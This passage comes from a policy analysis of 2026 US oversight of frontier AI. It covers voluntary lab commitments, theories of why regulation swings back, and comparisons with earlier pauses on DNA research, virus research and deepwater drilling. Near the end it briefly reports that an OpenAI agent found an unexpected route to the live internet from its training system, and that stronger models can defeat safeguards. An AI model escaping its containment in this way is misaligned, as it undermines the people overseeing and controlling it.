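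The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology is to write the report. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This is much broader than the June order, which deals only with hacking. Who writes the report may matter as much as what it covers, because David Sacks, who helped persuade Trump to cancel the first version of the order, co-chairs the council.

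On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out from a White House statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
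| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary. Companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish, and the board meeting is only a goal. Anthropic and OpenAI may need to do little to meet the hiring deadline, since both have already given access to outside evaluators such as METR. Signatories that have never done so will have more work to do.

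Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle how much the auditor may publish, an issue already raised by METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Even a harsh audit would not stop a release, because none of the dates agreed on 3 December depends on a model passing a test. To hold a model back, the government would still have to ask the company, as it did with OpenAI, or use another law, as it did against Anthropic.

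## Why might official attitudes swing back to deregulation?

Officials could end most of the 2026 review without asking Congress, because it consists of an executive order, an unpublished framework and a set of voluntary promises. According to the pendulum argument they probably will, since official attitudes to a technology swing between alarm and indifference. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

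1. Officials turn to oversight when some event makes a danger vivid, as Mythos did for hacking.
2. The public and most politicians lose interest after a while, even if the danger remains.
3. The companies that oversight burdens do not lose interest, so their influence grows as other people's attention drifts.
4. Once some oversight exists, fewer people ask for more.
5. Only the wishes of current officials hold the oversight in place.
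6. So officials will sooner or later relax it or give it up.

The claims about attention, public demand and companies come from three theories that scholars developed for other subjects, and the theories differ on where the swing ends. Anthony Downs expected public attention to settle at a low level. Christopher Wlezien expects demand for more regulation to stop once policy reaches the level people prefer. John Coffee expects regulation to drift towards what the industry wants, and his is the only one of the three theories that leads directly to deregulation.

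### Fading attention

Downs, an American economist, described the "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on environmental politics, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. The cycle has five stages. First, a problem is serious but alarms only some experts. Second, dramatic events alarm the public, who are confident that someone can fix the problem quickly. Third, people slowly realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. Fifth, the issue receives little attention, with occasional revivals.

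Downs did not think every problem went through this cycle. Those that do usually hurt a minority, often less than 15% of the population, and result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also no longer exciting, if they ever were. Hacking by AI has the first two of these traits, since few Americans have suffered from it and many more find the same models useful, but it is still exciting.

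Downs also thought conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, but the danger from frontier models can keep growing after people notice it, because developers keep building more capable ones. A new incident can then restart the cycle before it has finished, as the Hugging Face break-in did three months after Mythos.

The pendulum argument also leaves out Downs's remark that institutions created during the excitement "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's War on Poverty and still existed in 1972, though with far less money than it needed. A successor agency replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981. But other departments took over some of its programmes, including Head Start, which still provides preschool education for poor children.

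*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the federal government. It recorded 2,071 times officials created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes. In five areas with data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, showed no such rise.

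These figures count reorganisations, which can weaken a policy as easily as strengthen it. For example, turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI might well have counted as activity. Even so, if official attitudes had swung all the way back, most of these policy areas would have been as quiet after the peak as before it.

Peters and Hogwood also found that Downs had left unclear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. The timing matters because a programme that already exists has employees and clients who will defend it. With the AI review, the complaints about cost came first. Industry representatives got the review window cut from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order, which created no agency whose staff would lose their jobs if a president revoked it.

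### Companies keep paying attention

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that financial regulation follows a "Regulatory Sine Curve", tightening after a crash and then weakening. He starts from Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, in which a small group with a lot at stake usually out-organises a large group whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore tend to beat investors and depositors. After a crash, ambitious politicians can organise an angry public against them. When the anger subsides, the banks regain their advantage, and the new law is weakly implemented, then feebly enforced, then amended.

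The main case in Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. By 2018, regulators had drafted rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them, and Congress had raised the size at which a bank faces especially close supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the first figure was probably too low and the second may be too high, so some of the retreat corrected real mistakes. He also says the rules still in force were better than those before the crisis. The retreat was therefore only partial, whereas a true sine curve would have fallen back to its starting level.

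Governments don't always retreat from regulation quickly. American securities laws of the 1930s survived for about fifty years with little change. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains, and that the laws were better aimed at them. The danger that one bank's failure will bring down others is more abstract, and no group naturally pushes for protection against it. Europe had seen no similar retreat by 2018. He attributes this to its fragmented politics, since no election can change who runs the whole European Union, whereas a single party can take control of the US Congress.

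*The Stock Market Response to a "Regulatory Sine Curve"* (Sun, Tam and Young, 2020), a Federal Reserve paper, found that financial oversight generally increases after a recession and wanes as the economy recovers. This supports the pattern Coffee describes more than his explanation of it, because regulators could relax during a recovery without any lobbying. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2015) found that small organisations had joined with other groups in a "stability alliance", which kept the industry from dominating the rule-writing as much as it had before. The bank threshold was raised three years after that paper came out, so the alliance may only have slowed deregulation.

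AI safety has the same weakness as financial stability, since nobody can point to the people a successful review protected. But Coffee's theory depends on an industry that wants less regulation, and leaders of AI companies argued on both sides before Trump signed the June order.

Individual companies also change their positions on regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) reports that Sam Altman asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023 and told Congress two years later that it was not needed. By September 2026 he was endorsing a slowdown.

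The timing also fits poorly with Coffee's theory that opponents of regulation gain ground once interest fades. Opponents of the review won their biggest concession, the shorter window, only weeks after Mythos, when official alarm was close to its height.

### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, describes a mechanism that requires neither boredom nor lobbying. People in a cold room want more heat, and stop wanting it once the room is warm enough. He applies this to policy with a short equation:

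$$R = P^{*} - P$$

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the public's demand for more. If R is negative, the public wants less.

Wlezien tested the idea on American government spending, using surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured R as the percentage who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much". Demand for more spending fell when Congress approved more, both for defence and across a set of five social programmes. Nobody can observe P* directly, so for defence he estimated it from how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

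Suppose someone could rate the strictness of AI oversight from 0 to 100. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Preferred level, P* | Actual level, P | Demand for more, R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a new law | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| After a strict law | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| After an AI-run attack on hospitals | 80 | 70 | +10 |

Once the strict law is in place, people want less regulation because the rules are stricter than they ever wanted, even though they worry about AI exactly as much as before. The attack then raises their preferred level of regulation by 20 points, above what the law requires, so they want more regulation again.

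Wlezien's thermostatic model also predicts a reaction against deregulation. If officials responded to the −10 by cutting the actual level of regulation from 70 to 20, demand for more would jump to +40. As long as the preferred level stays at 60, policy should settle around 60, twice as strict as it was before the law. The model therefore explains why enthusiasm for regulation might cool, but it gives no reason to expect policy to return to its level before the law.

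The model works only where the policy is clear and people care about it. The 2026 review is very unclear because its rules are secret. If the government raised the level of oversight to 70 and people still believed it was 30, they would go on demanding 30 points more. The opposite mistake is a bigger danger for supporters of oversight. A well-publicised voluntary accord could convince people that the level was 70 when it was still 30, and they would stop demanding more.

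The thermostatic model may also not fit AI. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, argues that opinion follows this model on partisan issues, but not on nonpartisan issues or on those where society's values are slowly changing. According to Brookings, American voters were less polarised on technology than on many other subjects in 2025.

### Rules that outlast the alarm

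Other scholars expect a burst of government activity to leave permanent institutions behind. Jones and Baumgartner (2010), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, describe long periods of stability interrupted by sudden changes, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. During a burst of enthusiasm, politicians create new institutions, often without serious opposition, and these can run policy for decades after most people have stopped paying attention.

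Official attitudes last longest when they have a "policy monopoly". This requires an organisation that controls who takes part in decisions, and an idea that few politicians would oppose, such as economic growth or patriotism. Experts protect the monopoly by telling outsiders that the subject is too technical for them. It weakens when people who had ignored the issue start to see it differently and claim a say.

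Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, treat Wlezien's thermostat as a case of negative feedback, where a push in one direction produces a push back. Sudden change comes from positive feedback. For a time, politicians talk about a danger because voters are worried, and voters worry more because politicians are talking about it. Baumgartner and Jones think any full account of politics needs both processes, though the two do not operate on the same issue at the same time.

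The 2026 review has only half of a policy monopoly, because it is hard to oppose but no agency has secure control of AI policy. Few American politicians will speak against national security, and the NSA can tell critics that they lack the clearance to judge its hacking benchmark. But the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and the SI Force all have some part in AI policy. If the NSA became the accepted tester, its reviews could continue for decades with hardly any public interest. If the agencies keep fighting over that role, opponents of review can look for allies among them.

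Robert Higgs, an economic historian, expected government to keep much of the power it gains in a crisis, which he called the ratchet effect. Econlib's summary of his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* says that federal power grew during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, and shrank after each, but never to its earlier level. Some economists objected that certain crises had no lasting effect on public spending. Higgs replied, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that his theory was never only about spending. His reply matters for AI because reviewing a few models a year costs so little that it would barely show up in a budget.

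Econlib cites Dodd-Frank as a recent example of the ratchet, while Coffee cites it as an example of retreat, because they measure from different points. If the strictness of bank regulation went from 30 before the crisis to 70 in 2010 and 50 in 2018, Coffee would see a fall of 20 since 2010 and Higgs a rise of 20 since before the crisis. People who argue about whether AI policy will "swing back" should say which starting point they are using. If the White House shortened the review to ten days, it would be retreating from the June order but still doing more than it did in 2025.

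Several crises in a row may have a larger effect than one. A symposium on Higgs's work, described by the Independent Institute, includes an account of how Washington expanded its nuclear programme in response to Nazi Germany and then to a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. The AI incidents of April, July and September 2026 were much smaller, but each new one also came before officials had finished responding to the last.

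### China, delay and warnings that fail

Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to deregulate even if the public stays worried. In September 2026, Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei and others had asked for, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called the companies' fears a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

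David Sacks made a more careful argument. He wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that it already has a motive to do so because it could face huge product-liability claims after a damaging cyberattack. Liability does give companies a reason to be careful, but courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei describes. A company that slows down alone also falls behind its competitors, which is why the laboratories asked for a common rule.

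In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes three assumptions that he says the rivalry argument depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that going faster makes a country safer. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment, though much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. On the third, he argues that unregulated AI would spread tools for hacking and biological weapons to America's enemies.

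His point about short leads can work against him, because each week of delay matters more when the lead is small. If the United States were six months ahead, a 90-day review would use up half of the lead and a 30-day review a sixth. A better reply is that the June order delays release but not training, so a developer can work on its next model while the NSA tests the last one. The country still loses some weeks of using the new model, which matters, but its researchers don't fall a month behind.

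China has also become harder to describe as racing ahead recklessly. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

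These statements weaken the claim that Beijing would never accept limits. But they do not show that any Chinese laboratory has held back a model, and China signed a similar warning at Bletchley in 2023. An American official who distrusts Beijing could read the essay as an attempt to persuade the country in the lead to slow down. To change that official's mind, China would probably have to let outsiders check what its laboratories were doing.

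Rivalry with China can also make government power over AI last longer. In the same symposium on Higgs, Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm apply his ratchet to American policy on China. The Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic in June 2026 used export-control law, and a president who wants to beat China is unlikely to give up that law. The rivalry argument therefore threatens a pause much more than it threatens a security test.

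Voters understand the drawbacks of delay more easily than geopolitics. When the government restricts a model, customers know what they are missing, as they did during the 18 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they can't see an attack that the restriction prevented. Once people have forgotten Mythos, the best defence of the review would be a list of faults that reviewers found and developers fixed, but the White House can't easily publish one because it keeps the framework secret.

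Warnings also lose their force if nothing happens. A quiet period is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose people think it equally likely that the danger of a major AI attack is 20% a year and that it is zero. Even if the warning is right, the chance of two quiet years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. After those two years, the probability that the warning was right should fall from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 39\%$$

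Politicians are unlikely to be so patient. In September, Amodei warned that a takeover of the internet could happen within twelve months. If it hasn't happened by the end of September 2027, his opponents will be able to quote that date against him, even though he said only that it could. Many people will also conclude that Anthropic exaggerated if software companies fix the flaws that Mythos found before criminals exploit them.

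### The record since 2023

American policy shifted towards oversight in October 2023, away from it in January 2025, and back towards it in June 2026. The party in power changed before the second shift but not before the third. None of the theories fully explains both of the later shifts.

| Theory | January 2025, new party | June 2026, same party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downs: attention fades | Weak fit; interest had probably faded, but the election set the date | Fits the alarm; too early to test the decline |
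| Coffee: industry outlasts the public | Partial fit; a new party removed a rule with few organised defenders | Partial fit; alarm led to a review, but opponents shortened it |
| Wlezien: demand falls as policy rises | Poor fit; Biden's order was mild and the public was still uneasy | Partial fit; less oversight should raise demand, but polls did not drive the decision |
| Jones and Baumgartner: bursts, then stability | Fits the survival of CAISI, not the loss of the reporting duty | Good fit; new agencies suddenly claimed the subject |
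| Higgs: crises leave powers behind | Fits the survival of CAISI, not the loss of the reporting duty | Fits the growth; too early to test what remains |

Coffee argues that America differs from Europe because one election can hand control to a party that opposes the earlier reform, and this is the best explanation for the swing in 2025. The public had not turned against regulation. Brookings cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American adults had concerns about AI. Trump could revoke Biden's order by himself, so he did not need the public to lose interest.

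The 2026 reversal looks much more like Jones and Baumgartner's account, in which institutions that had ignored an old problem begin to claim jurisdiction over it when people start to understand it in a new way. This is close to what happened after Mythos, when the Treasury and the intelligence agencies took over a subject that had belonged mainly to Commerce. The same president and party were in office, but they now saw AI safety as a matter of protecting banks and hospitals from hackers.

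Three shifts are very little evidence of a cycle. The fact that they alternated is no evidence at all, because a government that has just moved towards oversight can only reverse by moving away from it. The gaps between the shifts were similar, at 448 and 498 days, but averaging them to predict the next reversal, in September 2027, has no reliable basis. The electoral calendar set the date of the second shift, and the release of one company's model led to the third.

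The pendulum argument also can't be proven wrong unless it comes with a date, because almost every regulation gets looser eventually. A testable version would include a measure and a deadline, such as a prediction that officials will stop using the NSA's benchmark before the next president takes office in January 2029.

Leicht uses the same image to predict the opposite in *Failing the Future*, written about 15 months after Trump's inauguration. He tells supporters of rapid AI development that nobody seriously believes "the pendulum will never swing back" towards comprehensive regulation. He thinks their strategy of blocking every bill will fail because it leaves others to write the eventual rules, lets careless companies cause harms that anger the public, and gives moderate politicians nothing to defend in the 2028 primaries. He expects resistance to regulation to crumble around then.

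Brookings predicted a backlash in May 2025, and oversight did return about a year later. Brookings listed cyberattacks among the problems, but it expected public demand to bring regulation back, whereas the White House acted mainly on evidence of what Mythos could do.

Leicht's forecast is compatible with the pendulum argument, because a government can drop a voluntary review and still pass a statute later. For example, a president could let the NSA's tests lapse in 2027, and Congress could pass a licensing law in 2029 after an attack that those tests might have prevented.

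## What happened after earlier pauses on other technologies?

The pendulum argument is about official attitudes to technology in general, so it can be tested against the history of other technologies. American scientists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and the US government paused deepwater drilling in 2010 and some virus research in 2014. Enough time has passed to see what followed and why the controls later loosened. Relaxing the rules was sensible if the technology turned out to be safer than people had feared. It would support the pendulum argument only if it came from lobbying or a change of government.

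### Recombinant DNA, 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have spliced together from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the second step after another biologist objected. By June 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing easy, and participants at a scientific conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, though the technique had not harmed anyone.

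On 18 July 1974, the academy's committee, chaired by Berg, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA from other viruses or to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that replicate inside bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and work in the rest of the field continued.

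The scientists reviewed the recombinant DNA moratorium themselves. About 150 of them, including some 60 from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Four or five people, including James Watson, opposed the final statement. The scientists replaced the moratorium, which had lasted about seven months, with a scale of precautions under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and a few remained off limits. They had to guess at the risks because they had put off the experiments that could have measured them.

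The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned this scale into guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. They bound only researchers funded by NIH, but other agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, later admitted that the guidelines had lacked a procedure for revising them. He recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed changes within six months but hardly changed for two and a half years. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists appealed strongly against the bills, and none reached the floor of either chamber.

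NIH then relaxed its guidelines quickly, as *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes. A revised version took effect in January 1979, and NIH lowered the precautions again in January and November 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80% of all studies. That year David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

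Good evidence supported these changes. The biologists who wrote the original rules had consulted too few experts on infectious disease, who thought it unlikely that anyone could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A 1977 workshop brought together what researchers knew about the bacteria. The National Academies later reported that the feared hazards had not appeared.

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright is more suspicious, treating the assessment of the risks as partly political and giving industry's influence a larger role. Wright has a point, because many of the people judging the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. But the vote against a voluntary code shows that they did not get everything they asked for, and half a century of work with K-12 has supported their judgement of that strain.

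The guidelines were still in force in 2026. In August, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified germs, and reduce the rules for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The local safety committees that the guidelines established would continue, even though few people still care about recombinant DNA as a political issue.

### Viruses made more dangerous, 2014

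Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. Two groups made headlines in 2012 by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could pass between ferrets through the air. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that flu researchers responded with a year-long voluntary moratorium. The government stepped in two years later, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories.

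On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) says the pause was to allow time to weigh the benefits and risks. NIH first identified 18 existing projects that might be affected. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that NIH's director later counted 21, of which 10 received exemptions.

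A federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, finished its review in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of the research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and that existing policies did not fully cover that subset. It also thought that some studies should not go ahead at all.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The framework mattered little in practice. Its reviewers examined only four projects while it was in force, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the department's emergency-preparedness office. They saw a project only after it had passed scientific review and the funding agency had referred it.

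The Covid-19 pandemic revived the issue, partly because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months.

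The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) published on 20 July, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including making a germ spread more easily, helping it to evade a vaccine, and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies to any biological agent that could cause serious harm, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. Researchers whose proposals might fall under the ban must submit them to a single independent body, which should reply within 90 days where practicable. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded experiments or most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new agents.

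The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who wanted stricter oversight of pathogen research, said that the new US rules could prove either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an officer of the American Society for Microbiology who would rather invest in safe laboratories than prohibit research that could help prevent disease.

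The suspension will continue until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The policy sets two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. By September 2026 this second pause had lasted 16 months, with no fixed end date.

### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig. Oil was still pouring into the sea at the end of May, when Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, stopping 33 rigs. The order covered all drilling in more than 500 feet of water but let maintenance of existing wells continue (Killalea, *Ruling halts Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium for now*).

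Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He said a court would probably find it "arbitrary and capricious", according to Petroleum News. Courts use that standard to judge whether an agency has given adequate reasons for a decision. Feldman did not accept that one blowout showed that every deepwater rig was dangerous. An appeals court left the ruling in place.

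On 12 July, Salazar issued a second suspension, which covered rigs by their type of blowout preventer, a stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency, rather than by water depth. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* says that he asked Michael Bromwich, the head of the offshore regulator, to consult industry and outside experts and write a report. The Washington Times (2010) reported that drilling companies complained that the new ban covered exactly as many rigs as the old one.

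Bromwich concluded in early October that drilling could resume under new safety rules. By then engineers had permanently sealed the BP well. On 12 October, seven weeks before the ban was due to expire, Salazar lifted it for operators that could "clear the higher bar" (Zeitvogel, 2010, *US lifts Gulf of Mexico deepwater drilling ban*).

The Obama administration lifted its deepwater drilling ban at a politically awkward time. Daly (2010), in *Obama administration lifts deepwater drilling ban*, noted that midterm elections were less than a month away and a drilling company's lawsuit was pending. Rowell (2010), in *After a Pause for Breath, Let's Drill Baby…*, written for a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, blamed pressure from the oil industry and the Gulf states. NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) called the decision premature because nobody yet knew what had caused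 the blowout. The presidential commission on the spill did not report until January 2011, when it blamed management failures at three companies and said the problems extended across the industry and its regulator.

The government did not approve the first permit for a new deepwater well until 28 February 2011, four and a half months after lifting its moratorium on deepwater drilling, because operators first had to show that they could contain a blowout. This requirement delayed drilling for about as long as the moratorium had.

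A permanent well-control rule followed in April 2016. It set stricter standards for blowout preventers and required inspections by outside organisations that the regulator had approved. President Trump ordered a review of the rule in April 2017, and the regulator revised it in 2019. By its own count, the regulator left 274 of the 342 provisions (about 80%) unchanged, but it no longer required outside inspectors to have its approval. The Biden administration tightened the rule again in 2023. For example, companies had to report equipment failures directly to the regulator and start investigating them within 90 days instead of 120.

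### Why the controls loosened

| | Recombinant DNA | Dangerous viruses | Deepwater drilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A new technique; no accident | Bird flu experiments, then laboratory accidents | A blowout that killed 11 people |
| Scope of the pause | Two kinds of experiment | 18 projects at first, 21 by a later count | 33 rigs |
| Who reviewed | The scientists themselves | A federal advisory panel | The Interior Department |
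| Length | 7 months | 38 months | 4.5 months, with a three-week gap |
| How it ended | A vote at Asilomar | A new review framework | Lifted seven weeks early |
| What replaced it | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Review before funding, 2017 | Safety rules, 2010; well-control rule, 2016 |
| Why controls loosened | Mainly evidence of safety | The review was over | Political pressure and new safeguards in 2010; a new government in 2019 |
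| What remained over ten years later | Guidelines and local committees | Federal review, now with a funding ban | Stricter rules for rigs, as of 2023 |

The DNA guidelines are the clearest example of rules being relaxed in response to evidence. A change of government doesn't explain it, because three of the revisions came before President Reagan took office in January 1981. Other industrial countries also relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters notes in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, and they did not all change governments when America did. Lobbying also contributed, because scientists helped defeat the bills in Congress, which left NIH free to relax its guidelines without a change in the law.

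The end of the virus pause in 2017 is harder to classify. The panel had not found the riskiest experiments safe, and Trump had taken office that January. But the Obama White House had published the outline of the new framework eleven days before Obama left office. Officials had also said from the start that the pause would last only as long as the review, so ending it was hardly a reversal of policy.

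Drilling is the best evidence for the pendulum argument. The moratorium's early end looks at least partly political, although the sealed well and the new rules were also real reasons for it. The 2019 revision and its partial reversal in 2023 each followed a change of party, but neither change was large. Even a sympathetic administration left most of the rule alone, although the drilling industry has a lot of money and many allies in Congress.

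The later history of virus research is evidence against the argument. Trump suspended the research in May 2025, less than four months after he revoked Biden's order on AI. The same change of government tightened controls on virus research while loosening those on AI, probably because many of Trump's supporters blamed a laboratory for Covid-19. It also took a pandemic to produce the stricter policy. Without one, the only lasting result of the 2014 alarm might have been a framework that reviewed four projects.

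In all three cases, the rules were stricter ten years after the pause than before the event that triggered it. This refutes the claim that such moves always end in deregulation, if deregulation means a return to the starting point. The DNA rules were, however, loosened considerably after their strictest point. These three cases may also make regulation look more durable than it usually is, since historians are less likely to write about a pause that had no lasting effect.

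### Where the comparison with AI fails

The K-12 strain, first taken from a patient in the 1920s, stayed the same while scientists studied it, so what they learned in 1977 was still true when NIH exempted it from the DNA rules in 1981. But developers replace frontier models within months. If the NSA showed that one model posed little danger, that would be much weaker evidence about a more capable successor. The kind of evidence that justified relaxing the DNA rules will therefore be difficult to collect for AI.

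Officials could study the safeguards instead, since a company may use the same monitoring system for several models. But a stronger model can defeat a safeguard that worked against a weaker one. OpenAI believed its training system had no route to the live internet until an agent found one in September 2026.

Slow rules are also more dangerous when models are replaced quickly. NIH's guidelines barely changed for 30 months, and most of the harm was delay and irritation. The well-control rule took six years, but less than five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's first "Critical" rating for one of its own models. A test that officials wrote for Mythos Preview could have been obsolete by the time of that rating.

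An even bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. In 2010 the government knew where all 33 rigs were, and no operator could quickly duplicate one. The government could stop the rigs after the accident and take its time inspecting them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a later pause cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. Viruses are the closest parallel, because they reproduce themselves and a published genome cannot be recalled. But making a virus from its genome takes a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only enough computing power to run it.

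The government also had more control over the money and the sites. It paid for most of the research in the two biology cases, and it leased out the seabed where the rigs drilled. Frontier developers, by contrast, depend mainly on investors and private customers. The DNA case still offers some encouragement to supporters of the 2026 AI review, because companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly sent proposals to NIH's committee even though its guidelines did not bind them.

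They could wait for an answer more easily than an AI company can. Walters, who served three terms on that committee, thinks Asilomar and the guidelines set research back by two or three years at most, and the caution was arguably prudent. Amodei has asked for a delay of only one or two years in AI, and Trump has refused.

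## When does alarm about one AI capability last?

Alarm about recombinant DNA faded largely because the bacteria stayed the same while scientists studied them. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so alarm about what the models can do might last longer. This matters for the 2026 review because Order 14409 covers only hacking. Officials who stopped worrying about hacking would have little reason to continue the review.

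### Five conditions

Five conditions seem likely to keep officials worried about an ability:

1. Each new model shows the danger again.
2. Officials can measure the danger themselves.
3. A powerful institution would bear the loss.
4. There is a remedy short of a ban.
5. The ability spreads to models outside the review.

The point about repeated demonstrations comes from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who told GZERO Media that "Mythos is not a peak" and that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful within four months. GZERO's article concludes that voters will only become more worried.

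In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn of "governance by streetlight", where officials respond to the dangers they happen to know about and miss whatever companies conceal. They think Mythos was fairly easy to deal with because the owners of important software could use a private version to find and patch flaws before attackers did. A few weeks' head start may have been enough. Without such a remedy, they expect officials either to crack down or to accept the danger, and neither response would be a lasting review.

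Alarm may last longer when a powerful institution is at risk. No source says so, but it is a reasonable inference from how the Treasury and Federal Reserve chiefs called in the banks within days of the Mythos announcement. It also fits Coffee's argument that organised groups stay attentive after the public has lost interest. Banks have usually used that advantage to weaken the rules that apply to them, but here they would be asking for protection from someone else's product.

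The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to nine months. On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. We can only infer how this would affect official alarm. Attacks using free models would keep hacking in the news, which could sustain the alarm, but officials might also decide that it was pointless to review OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while exempting open-weight ones.

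### Hacking ability since Mythos

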